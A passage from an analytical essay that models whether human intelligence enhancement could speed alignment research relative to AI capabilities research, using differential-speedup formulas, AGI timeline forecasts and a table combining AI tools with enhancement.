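A delay reduces the benefit of enhancement even if it arrives before dangerous AI. If dangerous AI is further away than the delay, then

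share of alignment work done in time = [delay + differential effect × (years until dangerous AI − delay)] ÷ years alignment needs.

All years in this formula are years at the unaided pace of research. Suppose alignment needs 50 years of work and dangerous AI is 40 years away. Without help, alignment researchers would finish 80% of their work in time. An enhancement with a differential effect of 1.3 would let them finish all of it if the enhancement began today, or 89% if it began after 25 years.

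AI tools make the wait for enhanced researchers a bigger problem, because the tools speed up capabilities research in the meantime. Suppose dangerous AI is 40 years away at the old pace of progress, and the first enhanced researchers start work in 25 years. If progress continues at 1.7 times the old pace, dangerous AI will arrive in less than 24 years, before those researchers start. They could contribute only if dangerous AI were more than 42 years away at the old pace.

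### When AI might get there first

The forecasts in one survey leave a good deal of time for human enhancement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed AI experts and forecasters with strong track records in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

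The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. So if enhanced researchers could start work in the early 2050s, there would be about a 60% chance that AGI had not yet arrived.

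Those dates are probably too late. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that both groups underestimated progress on three earlier AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

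Some people who follow the latest results closely expect much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel accepts that the mathematical problems AI has solved are mostly well defined and that it has not developed new theories. But AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands them, so Patel expects this problem-solving ability to be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

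In the model, this means that capabilities research contains little uncheckable thinking. If the uncheckable share were 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the checkable share were 0.6, AI tools that are weak at uncheckable thinking would speed up capabilities research by a factor of 2.26 instead of 1.94.

Lifland and colleagues think that, if nobody deliberately slows development much, an AI company will probably reach the point in 2027 where it would rather rely on its AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

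Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't yet show that it can. Even his median date of 2040 is more than ten years before the first strongly enhanced researchers could start work.

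80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups, all of which have moved their dates earlier in recent years, and considers none of them especially reliable. AGI may therefore arrive later than 2030 or 2040, so enhancement is not certain to come too late.

### Why Benson-Tilsen still supports enhancement

Benson-Tilsen agrees that if AGI arrives within 15 years, germline enhancement will be almost useless against the risk. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes a substantial chance that AGI arrives within 10 years and a substantial chance that it takes many decades. Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI owes much of its skill to copying examples of human work, and that it still learns less efficiently than people and is worse at forming new concepts. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that explanation less convincing, although people had posed the most famous of the problems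 involved long before.

Even a small chance of a long wait has some value. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5% in every year that it hasn't arrived already, and that enhancement would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. It would then prevent the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened between those dates, reducing the total risk by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percentage points.

If the yearly chance is 10%, the reduction is only about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen considers even that very valuable, and notes that few people work on enhancement. But the calculation assumes that enhancement eventually makes the world safe. If it had a 20% chance of doing so, the reductions would be 1 point and 0.2 points.

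A pause in AI development could give enhanced children time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen argues that reaching a lasting solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. However, a pause would probably not stop the search for new ideas, which Benson-Tilsen calls Blue research and which involves little waiting. In the model, an enhancement that doubled all thinking would speed up Blue research and alignment research equally, so its differential effect would fall to 1 and alignment research would gain no relative advantage. Alignment researchers would still benefit from the extra years.

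### Enhanced people working with AI

If enhanced researchers arrive in time, they will use AI tools too. They may contribute most by judging AI-produced work that nobody can test, which would raise *b*.

The reviewer in the earlier example, who accepts one in five of the wrong answers among an AI's 50 attempts, accepts 4.8 answers for each one that is right. If it takes a month to find out whether an accepted answer holds up, the team spends 4.8 months for each right answer. An enhanced reviewer who accepted only one in ten of the wrong answers would reduce this to 2.9 months. If all the uncheckable work were of this kind, *b* would rise from 1.2 to about 2, which is enough for AI tools to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

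The example is optimistic because the further work always reveals when an answer is wrong. If it didn't, ordinary reviewers might never learn that the enhanced reviewer was better than they were.

The effects of AI tools and enhancement might multiply each other. The table below is based on that assumption, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 1.2 for AI tools.

| Researchers using the AI tools | Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup | Differential effect |
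|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 1.94 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| People whose checkable thinking is 2 times as fast and uncheckable thinking 1.3 times | 2.21 | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| People whose thinking is all 2 times as fast | 2.45 | 2.91 | 1.19 |

Enhancement favours alignment more when researchers already have AI tools than when they don't. Doubling everyone's thinking would still double the speed of alignment research, but would speed up capabilities research by only another 27%, because AI tools have already shortened most of its other work but not the waiting. Even the weaker enhancement, which slightly favours capabilities on its own, raises the differential effect from 0.75 to 0.87. As before, this depends on companies not buying enough chips to remove the waiting.

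Even a few enhanced people could help. A small open model became better at recognising bad philosophical objections after training on a few hundred expert ratings. If enhanced people gave better ratings, developers could train an AI judge on those ratings that everyone in the field could use. Capabilities researchers might use it too, for example to choose experiments, and would then spend less time waiting.

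By the 2050s, though, AI may be better than enhanced people at conceptual reasoning as well. Enhanced people would then do little to speed up the research, but others might still want them to check the AI's work if there were no other good reason to trust it.
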